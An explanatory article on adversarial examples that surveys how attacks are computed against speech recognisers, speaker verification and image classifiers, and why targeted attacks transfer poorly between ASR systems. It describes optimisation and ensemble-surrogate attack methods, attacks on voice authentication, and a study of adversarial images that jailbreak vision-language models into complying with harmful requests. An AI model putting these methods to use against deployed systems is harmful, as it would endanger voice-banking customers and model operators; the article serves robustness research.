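# Why adversarial attacks transfer poorly between speech recognition systems, and how speaker recognition and image classifiers compare

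## How speech and speaker recognition work, and what it means for an attack to transfer

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Speaker recognition determines who is speaking, whatever the words. Voice assistants, captioning services and telephone banks use these technologies, and both now rely mainly on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps, using example data.

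An attacker can make a neural network err by adding a small, carefully computed change to an input, while a person notices little or nothing. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers studied the effect first in image classifiers and later in speech systems. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it was not made for. Examples made for one image classifier often transfer to another. But audio that makes one speech recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choosing has usually failed on every other recogniser, even one trained in exactly the same way. Why this happens, and how general it is, depends a good deal on how these systems turn sound into words.

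### From sound to features

A recording is a list of air pressure measurements, or samples, taken at regular intervals. Recordings for ASR usually hold 16,000 samples per second, each typically a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Capturing a wave requires at least two samples per cycle, so 16,000 samples per second can capture frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone networks pass only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so any part of a perturbation above that limit is lost on a phone call.

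*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker systems, describes the classic pipeline that turns those samples into text. A detector first finds the stretches that contain speech, and a filter removes high frequencies. The system then cuts the audio into overlapping frames, usually about 20 milliseconds long, which is 320 samples. Speech changes constantly, but it is steady enough within a frame to analyse as a single sound. Many recent systems start a new 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second recording yields 98 complete frames.

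Each frame goes through a fixed calculation whose result is a short list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC). A Fourier transform works out how much energy the frame has at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools those energies into bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, because human hearing separates low pitches more finely, and their spacing follows the mel scale:

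m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m is the pitch in mels. (The 2020 survey prints the magnitude of the spectrum in place of f, but the scale converts frequencies, not intensities.) A tone of 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the one from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers fewer than 15.

Next the system takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, since hearing also responds to loudness roughly logarithmically. Many newer recognisers stop here and pass these "log-mel" values to the network. The MFCC calculation has one more step, a cosine transform that keeps the broad shape of the spectrum and drops much of the fine detail. The broad shape reflects the position of the tongue and lips, which distinguishes one speech sound from another, while the fine detail mostly reflects the vibration of the vocal cords. According to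 *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (2025), a textbook chapter by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, the usual result is 39 numbers per frame: 12 coefficients, an energy value, the rates at which these 13 change, and the rates at which those rates change.

Feature extraction discards information, so quite different waveforms can produce nearly the same features. Signal-processing attacks exploit this by altering audio in ways that change what a person hears but barely change the features, or the reverse. Abdullah and colleagues point out that these attacks depend less on the particular neural network, because many systems use similar feature extraction. The dispute over transfer mostly concerns optimisation attacks, which find a perturbation by following a model's gradients or estimates of them.

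### From features to text

The features go to a neural network. In DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that attack researchers have used heavily, this is a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used a version that divides audio into 50 frames a second. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols (the 26 letters, the space and a special "blank"), so one second of audio becomes a table of 1,400 probabilities.

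To turn the table into text, a system has to handle sounds of different lengths, because a person may hold a vowel for ten frames and a consonant for two. The usual method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC model gives every frame a label, which can be a blank, then merges runs of the same label and deletes the blanks. Blanks let the model keep double letters. The frame labels "hheelllo" collapse to "helo", while "hheel_lo", with a blank between the l's written as an underscore, collapses to "hello".

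Many different labellings, or alignments, collapse to the same text. The word "cat" spread over six frames already has 84 of them. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives a case of 50 characters over 100 frames where the count approaches 10⁴⁰. The probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments, and the probability of one alignment is the product of its per-frame probabilities:

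P(text | audio) = Σ over alignments of Π over frames of p(label in that frame | audio)

Alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame can share one running total, so the 10⁴⁰ terms don't have to be added one by one. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct transcript more probable under this formula.

When transcribing, the system has to search for a probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely label in each frame and collapses the result, which is fast but can miss the most probable text. Suppose there are two frames, and in each the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most likely alignment is two blanks, with probability 0.36, so greedy decoding outputs nothing. But the three alignments that collapse to "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Beam search avoids most such mistakes by keeping a short list of the most promising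 partial texts as it moves through the frames. It adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each partial text and drops the weakest candidates as it goes.

Given the audio, CTC treats each frame's label as independent of the others. Hannun gives the example of a speaker saying "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the transcript begins with "A", the next letters should probably be "AA", but a CTC model can't use the first letter to make that continuation more likely. Developers therefore often add a separate language model, which scores how plausible a word sequence is as text, and include its score in the beam search. Older recognisers split the task among more models. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes systems with separately trained models for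 sounds, pronunciation and language, and hybrids in which a neural network replaces only the sound model.

### Raw audio, pretraining and encoder-decoder models

DeepSpeech is no longer typical of ASR systems. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, organise their account of current ASR around encoder-decoder models and self-supervised models that decode with CTC. Both kinds of model differ from the classic pipeline in ways that matter for attacks.

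The best-known self-supervised recogniser in the attack literature is wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built at Facebook. It has no MFCC step. Instead, seven convolutional layers (small filters that slide along the signal) learn their own features directly from the audio samples. These layers output 49 vectors a second, or one about every 20 milliseconds, and each vector depends on 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer, a network that can relate every moment of the clip to every other, then processes the whole sequence.

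Training has two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the model receives audio without transcripts. About half of the time steps are hidden, and for each one the model must pick the correct sound representation from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones from the same recording. Developers then add an output layer for characters and fine-tune the model with CTC on transcribed speech. After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audio, ten minutes of transcribed speech were enough to reach a word error rate of about 5% on clean audiobook recordings. Baevski and colleagues leave the convolutional layers unchanged during fine-tuning, so two recognisers fine-tuned this way from the same pretrained model have identical weights in those first layers.

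Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an encoder-decoder model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, with no self-supervised stage (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments, sampled 16,000 times a second, and computes 80 log-mel values for a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns these values into a sequence of vectors, which a decoder uses to produce the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and English words average about 1.3 tokens.

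The decoder computes the probability of a transcript as a product over tokens, where each factor depends on the audio and all the previous tokens. Unlike a CTC network, it doesn't label frames and collapse the labels, and it is partly a language model. Once the decoder has produced the start of the attacker's sentence, its language modelling may help complete the rest. But a single unexpected token near the beginning changes the context for everything after it.

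### Speaker recognition

Speaker recognition means either identifying which of several known people is talking or verifying that a speaker is who they claim to be, as when a bank checks a caller's voice. Both tasks start much as ASR does, with frames, features and a neural network, but they need no decoding step because they don't produce text. Abdullah and colleagues describe the output as a probability for each speaker.

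Most modern systems reach their decision through an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents the voice in a recording of any length. Training draws recordings of the same person together in this space and pushes different people apart. When a customer enrols, the system stores the embedding e of their voice. A later recording produces an embedding u, and the system compares the two, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

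s = (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The score s is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards −1 as they diverge. The system accepts the caller if s reaches a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers, so the operator has to balance the two. For identification, the system compares the new recording with every enrolled voice and picks the one with the highest score. Some systems also apply a threshold so that they can reject strangers.

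Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an impostor's natural voice scores 0.3 against the customer's. The attacker can use any perturbation that raises this one score above 0.7, whereas an attack that makes a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence has to get a whole sequence of labels or tokens right.

### What the attacker computes

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can calculate how any change in the input alters the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit audio and observe the result, which may be only a line of text. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose, such as a particular command or customer's identity, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output.

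A targeted optimisation attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

min over δ of loss(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖²

where x is the original audio, f the model and t the output the attacker wants. For a CTC recogniser the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text t. It is about 6.9 when this probability is one in a thousand and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. The second term adds up the squares of all the changes to the samples, so loud perturbations cost more, and the constant c sets how much more. The gradient of the whole expression shows, for each sample, which direction of change would lower the total. The attack takes a small step in that direction and repeats, often thousands of times. An untargeted attack uses the correct transcript in place of t and reverses the sign of the loss, which drives the model away from the right answer without fixing where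 it ends up.

With white-box access, the method almost always works against an undefended recogniser. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. They made DeepSpeech output every one of these transcripts with every character correct. They fed the altered files directly to the model rather than playing them through a loudspeaker.

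An attacker without white-box access can estimate gradients by sending the model many slightly different inputs. Alternatively, the attacker can rely on transfer, computing the perturbation on a surrogate model whose internals are available and then trying the adversarial example on the target model, meaning the system under attack. (The term "targeted attack" uses the word differently, for an attack with a chosen output.) The surrogate may be a public recogniser or a model that the attacker has trained on the target model's answers.

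The formula includes only the surrogate, so the optimisation doesn't favour perturbations that also work on other models. Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the two models happen to respond. Carlini and Wagner saw a smaller version of this problem without changing the network. They refined their attack to produce quieter perturbations, assuming that DeepSpeech would decode greedily. When they switched to beam search, the output was often closer to the chosen phrase than to the original one, but it no longer matched the chosen phrase exactly.

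Definitions of transfer also differ in strictness. The 2020 survey counts an adversarial example as transferring if both the model it was made for and a different model misclassify it. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, require both models to output the label that the attacker chose. A perturbation that makes the second model transcribe a sentence as nonsense therefore meets only the survey's definition. Examples made on model A may work on model B even if those made on B fail on A, so researchers often report an average over all pairs.

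### Measuring errors, loudness and success

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a reference text and counts the fewest word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate them, divided by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which a recogniser made six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions. These ten errors give a WER of 76.9%. The rate has no upper limit, because insertions count as errors and the output can be longer than the reference. If the speaker says "call home" and the recogniser outputs five unrelated words, the two substitutions and three insertions give a WER of 250%.

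Formatting differences can inflate the word error rate (WER). "I'm" and "I am" mean the same, but a literal comparison counts errors. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and punctuation before comparing texts, which lowered the measured WER by as much as half on several datasets. An attack study that skips this step may count formatting differences as errors caused by the perturbation, particularly when it compares models that format text differently.

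For loudness the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with the perturbation in the role of the noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²) decibels

At an SNR of 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation and, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, about 32 times its typical amplitude. At 10 dB the power ratio is 10 and the amplitude ratio is about 3, and at 40 dB they are 10,000 and 100. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, but not always a less noticeable one, because people hear some sounds more easily than others at the same power.

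Decibel figures from different papers are not always comparable. Carlini and Wagner report a mean of −31 dB for their basic attack and −38 dB for the refined one, but their scale compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the speech, and lower numbers mean a quieter perturbation. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the speech with that of the perturbation, so higher numbers mean a quieter perturbation. On Carlini and Wagner's scale, a click one sample long and as tall as the loudest peak in a one-second clip measures 0 dB, the same as a perturbation as loud as the speech. If the clip is sampled at 16 kHz and the average (root-mean-square) amplitude of the speech is a tenth of its peak, the click's SNR is about 22 dB.

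Success rates need the most care, because the same audio file can succeed completely by one measure and fail completely by another. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, derive two scores from the WER. The targeted score is 1 minus the WER measured against the attacker's text, with a minimum of zero. The untargeted score is the WER measured against what the speaker said, with a maximum of 100%. Suppose the speaker says "the meeting starts at noon", the attacker wants "open the front door now", and the recogniser outputs "a greeting charts that moon". All five words differ from the spoken sentence, so the untargeted score is 100%. All five also differ from the attacker's sentence, so the targeted score is 0%.

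Something close to this happened when Olivier and colleagues made adversarial examples on other models, at an average SNR of 30 dB, and tested them on a Transformer recogniser that had no self-supervised pretraining and normally got only 2.3% of words wrong. The untargeted score was 90.56% and the targeted score was 6.49%. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner called untargeted examples mostly uninteresting for audio, arguing that a misspelt word in a transcript does an attacker little good. But a transcript with nine words in ten wrong matters to people who depend on captions or who want to keep a conversation from being transcribed.

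Partial credit also makes targeted scores harder to interpret. If the recogniser in the example had output "open the front door", the targeted score would be 80%, but the attack would count as a failure under an exact-match rule like the one in the 2018 experiments. Small positive scores can arise by chance, because unrelated English sentences share common words and letters. Olivier and colleagues found that two random sentences differ by about 80 to 85% when compared by character instead of by word, so on that scale they treat only targeted scores above roughly 20% as a sign that the attack has partly worked.

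## How well attacks transfer between image classifiers

Attacks on speech recognisers are considered poor at transferring mainly in comparison with attacks on image classifiers. But transfer rates for image attacks vary greatly depending on whether the attack is targeted. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a pug succeeds if it produces any other label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "sea lion". In 2016, untargeted examples usually transferred between large image classifiers, but targeted ones almost never did. Targeted transfer has improved a great deal since then, but it still varies widely between pairs of models.

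### The early studies

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured untargeted transfer between classifiers of handwritten digits. They used MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with ten possible labels. They trained five neural networks of the same design on separate sets of 10,000 images and tried each network's adversarial examples on the other four. At least 49% of the examples transferred in every pairing. With logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, the figure was above 94%. The attack on the neural networks could change each pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, which is a large change.

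Transfer between different kinds of classifier varied more. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the kind of model used to make them. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, whose internals they couldn't see. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a logistic regression model to imitate the answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with this surrogate model, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Liu, Chen and colleagues noted in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) that Papernot and colleagues had supplied the training data for the classifiers they attacked. The result therefore doesn't show how well the attack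 would have worked on a finished commercial image recognition product.

Liu and colleagues chose a harder task, ImageNet, which has photographs and 1,000 labels. They used five public networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 photographs from those that all five classified correctly, and for each one they picked by hand a target label far from the true one in meaning. The perturbations had an average root mean square deviation (RMSD) of about 23. RMSD is the square root of the average squared change to pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

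At that perturbation size, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks. The targeted examples all worked on the surrogate model, but the target model gave the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of them. Larger perturbations didn't help. Even when Liu and colleagues only required the chosen label to be among the target model's top five, the best success rate was 10%.

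### Combining several surrogate models

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation which fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore computed one perturbation on an ensemble of four networks and tried it on the fifth. For a targeted attack, the quantity to minimise is

−log Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x + δ)

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate model i gives to the chosen label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Here all four weights were equal. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one network now gains little, because it has to raise the average.

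With this method, the fifth network gave the chosen label for 46% of the images when it was ResNet-50, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples made on an ensemble transferred at least 94% of the time, and their perturbations were smaller, with an RMSD of about 17 compared with about 30 for the targeted examples.

With this formula, the loss can be low even if some surrogate models don't give the chosen label. If three networks give that label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is still about 0.75. In the experiment, individual networks in the ensemble gave the chosen label for 63% to 99% of the images.

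Liu and colleagues then submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service with a different set of labels. They judged that 76% of the targeted examples made on an ensemble produced labels irrelevant to the true content, but only 18% produced labels close in meaning to the target label. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Longer optimisation and a different loss

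Targeted attacks transferred poorly partly because researchers stopped them too early. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, observed that most studies used 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack but far too few for a targeted one. They ran 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. At each step they also randomly resized and padded the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation would fit the surrogate model's details less closely.

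Zhao and colleagues also changed the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the chosen label. Its gradient with respect to the label's raw score, or logit, is p − 1. Once the surrogate model gives the label a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01 and further steps achieve little. Their loss is the negative of the logit. Its gradient is always −1, so the attack keeps raising the logit long after the surrogate model has started to misclassify the image.

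When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, a related network, the usual loss produced the chosen label for 26.9% of images after 20 steps and 42.6% after 300. The new loss raised these figures to 29.3% and 72.5%. It did much worse against Inception-v3, which has a rather different structure, reaching 9.4% from ResNet-50 and 0.9% from VGG-16. Transfer also depended on direction, with 62.7% of examples made on ResNet-50 working on VGG-16 but only 11.2% of those made on VGG-16 working on ResNet-50.

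The choice of target label also affected transfer. Attacks using the new loss succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the label that the classifier ranked second for the unaltered image, and 52.8% of the time when it was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 labels. A study that lets the attacker choose a plausible wrong label will therefore report better targeted transfer than one that assigns labels at random.

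Zhao and colleagues also tested examples made on an ensemble of four networks against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. Of 100 images, the service returned the attacker's chosen label for 18 and no longer returned the correct label for 51. The first count is lenient, because the chosen label could appear anywhere in the list and labels with a similar meaning also counted.

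### Image transfer in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They collected more than 100 attack methods and tested them under the same conditions. In most of the tests, they made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The target models included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to image patches.

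A basic untargeted attack that follows the gradient for ten steps fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of the images and a standard vision transformer on only 7.5%. OPS, the best method in the comparison, averages gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and raised these rates to 98.8% and 90.6%. With the best current methods, untargeted transfer between ordinary image classifiers is thus close to complete, even across architectures.

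Targeted transfer is now common as well, but less dependable. A method called L2T searches for useful combinations of image transformations during the attack. On seven undefended target models, between 41.5% and 93.6% of its examples produced the chosen label, depending on the model. The standard vision transformer was again the hardest to fool. Attacks that combine surrogate models can also fail. A plain ensemble attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of images for each of the four transformer-based models.

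Defences make a large difference to targeted attacks, and a method's rank in one setting is a poor guide to its rank in another. L2T produced the chosen label on fewer than 3% of images for four of the five defended systems, but on 86.8% for the fifth. Oddly, OPS succeeded more often on the defended systems (36% to 70%) than on the undefended models (13% to 34%).

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods, which their inventors had compared with weak alternatives, did worse than older ones under the same conditions. Untargeted success rates can also be misleading. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, both weak and strong attacks mostly scored around 40%. That probably reflects mistakes the classifier makes on unaltered images, since the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success.

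It is unclear which networks make the best surrogates. Zhao and colleagues had more success with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 than with VGG-16 or Inception-v3. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that small, simple networks worked better. Examples made on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, transferred best for 8 of 14 attacks, while those made on large networks such as DenseNet-201 transferred worst. AlexNet was also the hardest network to transfer to for 8 of the 14. The studies used different attacks and success measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

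### Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an open-ended answer, so it resembles a speech recogniser more than a classifier does. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make such models comply with harmful requests. They tested more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model it was made for, but it had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared the same image encoder or language model. Images made on ensembles of eight models worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the ensemble.

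Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were nearly copies of each other. They started four models from identical weights and gave three of them extra training data. An image made for the model without extra data raised the score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. When they attacked eight very similar models at once, transfer to a ninth was nearly complete in most cases, but it failed completely if the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

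Later work has had more success. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports transfer between vision-language models whose internal representations of images were closely aligned. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% to 35% on three commercial models from 2024 when pixel values could change by at most 32 out of 255. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports better transfer to commercial models, though these remained harder to attack than open models because they differed more from the surrogate model.

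Another kind of attack tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered a picture so that several open image encoders represented it much like a second picture. Commercial models then gave descriptions related to the second picture, and the method did consistently better than earlier attacks. The failures of 2024 therefore don't show that image perturbations cannot transfer to vision-language models. But this attack needs only a description related to the second picture, while an attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular command needs specific words.

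### Comparing images with speech fairly

Comparisons between audio and image attacks have often mixed targeted attacks with untargeted ones. In 2018, for example, *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, by Zeng, Su and colleagues, contrasted the failure of targeted audio attacks to transfer with the untargeted image attacks of Papernot and colleagues. The paper also cited the targeted image results of Liu and colleagues, but those came from ensembles of four networks, and audio researchers had no comparably effective method at the time.

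A fair comparison must match at least the attack's goal, the number of possible outputs, the similarity of the models and the size of the perturbation. The table lists the main image results alongside the 2022 speech result in which the same audio scored very differently on the two goals.

| Experiment | Goal | Possible outputs | Surrogate and target models | Perturbation size | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
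| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Any wrong digit | 10 | Same design, different training images | Up to 30% of the brightness range per pixel | 49% or more |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016, one surrogate | Any wrong label | 1,000 | Different networks | RMSD about 23 out of 255 | 61–95% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016, one surrogate | One chosen label | 1,000 | Different networks | RMSD about 23 out of 255 | 0–4% |
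| Liu and colleagues, 2016, four surrogates | One chosen label | 1,000 | Different networks | RMSD about 30 out of 255 | 11–46% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2020, one surrogate | One chosen label | 1,000 | Different architectures | At most 16 out of 255 per pixel value | 1–73% in the main test |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026, L2T | One chosen label | 1,000 | ResNet-50 to seven undefended models | At most 16 out of 255 per pixel value | 42–94% |
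| Gupta and colleagues, 2025 | One chosen label | 10 | Same design and data, different random seed | Limits from 0.25 to 1.0 per input value | Equal to or slightly below the rate on the surrogate |
| Olivier and colleagues, 2022 | Any wrong transcript | Practically unlimited | Different recognisers | SNR about 30 dB | Untargeted score 91% |
| Olivier and colleagues, 2022 | One chosen sentence | About 10²⁶ for five words | Different recognisers | SNR about 30 dB | Targeted score 6% |

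Early image results resemble the speech result when attacks with the same goal are compared. In both, untargeted attacks transferred well, and targeted attacks from a single surrogate model failed almost completely. Targeted attacks later came to transfer better between image classifiers than between speech recognition systems, as image researchers found better methods.

The number of possible outputs probably explains some of this gap. Olivier and colleagues note that a vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences, and suggest that this is why such "very targeted" attacks transfer less well. If each word transferred independently with a probability of 72.5%, the rate that Zhao and colleagues reached from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 in their main test, a five-word sentence would transfer 20% of the time. At 4%, the best single-surrogate rate in 2016, it would transfer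 about once in ten million attempts. The number of possible sentences is only a rough guide to difficulty, because words are not independent and a sentence that differs from the spoken one by a single word should be an easier target than an unrelated one, much as a second-ranked label is easier than a last-ranked one.

The image experiments also use larger perturbations, which helps attacks transfer. If the pixel values of a photograph have a root mean square of 130, an RMSD of 23 corresponds to an SNR of about 15 dB, and a change of 16 to every pixel value to about 18 dB. Relative to the original signal, these perturbations have roughly four to six times the amplitude of one at 30 dB. Eyes and ears differ too much for these figures to show which change is more noticeable, but size clearly affects transfer. When Zhao and colleagues halved their pixel limit from 16 to 8 in a test with ten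 target labels, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 75.9% to 44.5%. With an ensemble of four ResNets, it fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%.

Model similarity is harder to match, because networks that do the same task can differ a lot internally. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) describes a measure that scores how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional image networks score only between 0.32 and 0.57, yet attacks still transfer between many such networks.

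Gupta and colleagues removed most of these differences by training ten image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier label 20 images of one class as another class they had chosen. It worked about as well on classifiers they had not attacked as on those they had, even when they used only one surrogate model. In speech recognition, an attack that targets a chosen sentence usually fails to transfer even between systems that differ only in their random seed.

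## What theory predicts about transfer in images and in speech

Chosen-text attacks transfer very poorly between speech recognisers. Some explanations concern the models' gradients and apply to any kind of input, while others concern the structure of speech recognisers, especially the length of their output.

### Gradients and the first-order approximation

When an input changes very slightly, a model's loss changes almost in a straight line. Each audio sample or pixel value contributes its own change multiplied by the gradient at that point, and the contributions add up. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, built a theory of transfer on this approximation. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate model, g_t that of the target model, and ε the largest perturbation size allowed, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The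 attacker knows only g_s, so the best choice is to point the whole perturbation in that direction:

δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖

The target model's loss then rises by about

δ · g_t = ε ‖g_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the target model could follow g_t itself and raise the loss by ε‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer. If it is 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large for the same effect, which in audio lowers the SNR by 20 dB. In a targeted attack the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen output instead of raising the loss for the correct one, but the formula is otherwise the same.

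The formula contains two of the three quantities that Demontis and colleagues link to transfer. Gradient size, ‖g_t‖, depends only on the target model. The larger it is, the more damage any well-aimed perturbation does. Gradient alignment, cos θ, depends on both the surrogate model and the target. The third quantity is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit an irregularity that only that surrogate has.

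Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained the target models on 5,900 images and the surrogate models on 5,900 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each type of classifier, they compared a weakly regularised version with a strongly regularised one. (Regularisation is a constraint during training that favours simpler, smoother functions.) On average, strongly regularised models made better surrogates, even with only a fifth of the training data. Attacks also kept more of their white-box effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Experiments on Android malware detection gave broadly the same results. But these classifiers were small and had only two outputs, so any attack that caused an error produced the only wrong label. The experiments therefore can't explain why targeted attacks transfer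 less well than untargeted ones.

Alignment and transfer could also be correlated because similar models are alike in many other ways. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested the effect of alignment more directly by training eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. Alignment thus had a large effect, though some attacks transferred without it.

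### Why the number of dimensions is not the answer

Alignment might seem harder in audio because a recording contains so many numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions are nearly perpendicular when d is large. If we turn the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other direction, scaled to length 1. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d.

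One second of audio has 16,000 samples, which gives a typical cosine of 0.008. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives 0.0026. The image has more dimensions, so by this argument attacks should transfer less well between image classifiers than between speech recognition systems. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples and a typical cosine of 0.0025, almost the same as the image's.

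The number of dimensions also matters less than these small cosines suggest. If every value changes by about the same amount a, the total size of the perturbation is a√d. When this is multiplied by a typical cosine of 1/√d and the gradient size, the √d factors cancel, leaving a‖g_t‖. At a fixed change per value, extra dimensions make an unrelated perturbation less aligned with the gradient but also proportionally larger.

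Actual gradients of different image classifiers are only slightly better aligned than unrelated directions. In 2016 experiments on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04 for pairs of networks, roughly 4 to 15 times the typical chance value, and described the gradients as almost perpendicular. Most untargeted adversarial examples still transferred when the perturbation had an RMSD of about 23.

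The formula helps to explain this, because a weakly aligned perturbation can still work if it is large enough. When Liu and colleagues used perturbations with an RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6, they fooled the surrogate model on every image, but the other networks misclassified only 0% to 16% of them. At a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation would need to be 50 times as large to have the same first-order effect on another network with gradients of the same size. That would be an RMSD of 60 or more, well above the 23 that was usually enough. The comparison is rough, since the surrogate models might have failed at smaller perturbations and the attack recomputes the gradient at every step.

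The size of the perturbation alone accounts for some of the errors that transferred adversarial images cause. Random noise with an RMSD of about 24 made the five networks misclassify 14% to 33% of the images, compared with 61% to 95% for transferred adversarial examples. Size contributes less to the errors when the perturbation is quiet audio.

### Why errors transfer more easily than chosen labels

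Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction to see which labels five networks gave to the images around it. The boundary of the area with the correct label was similar for all five. Beyond it, the networks often gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack only has to cross the boundary, while a targeted attack has to reach the area with one particular wrong label.

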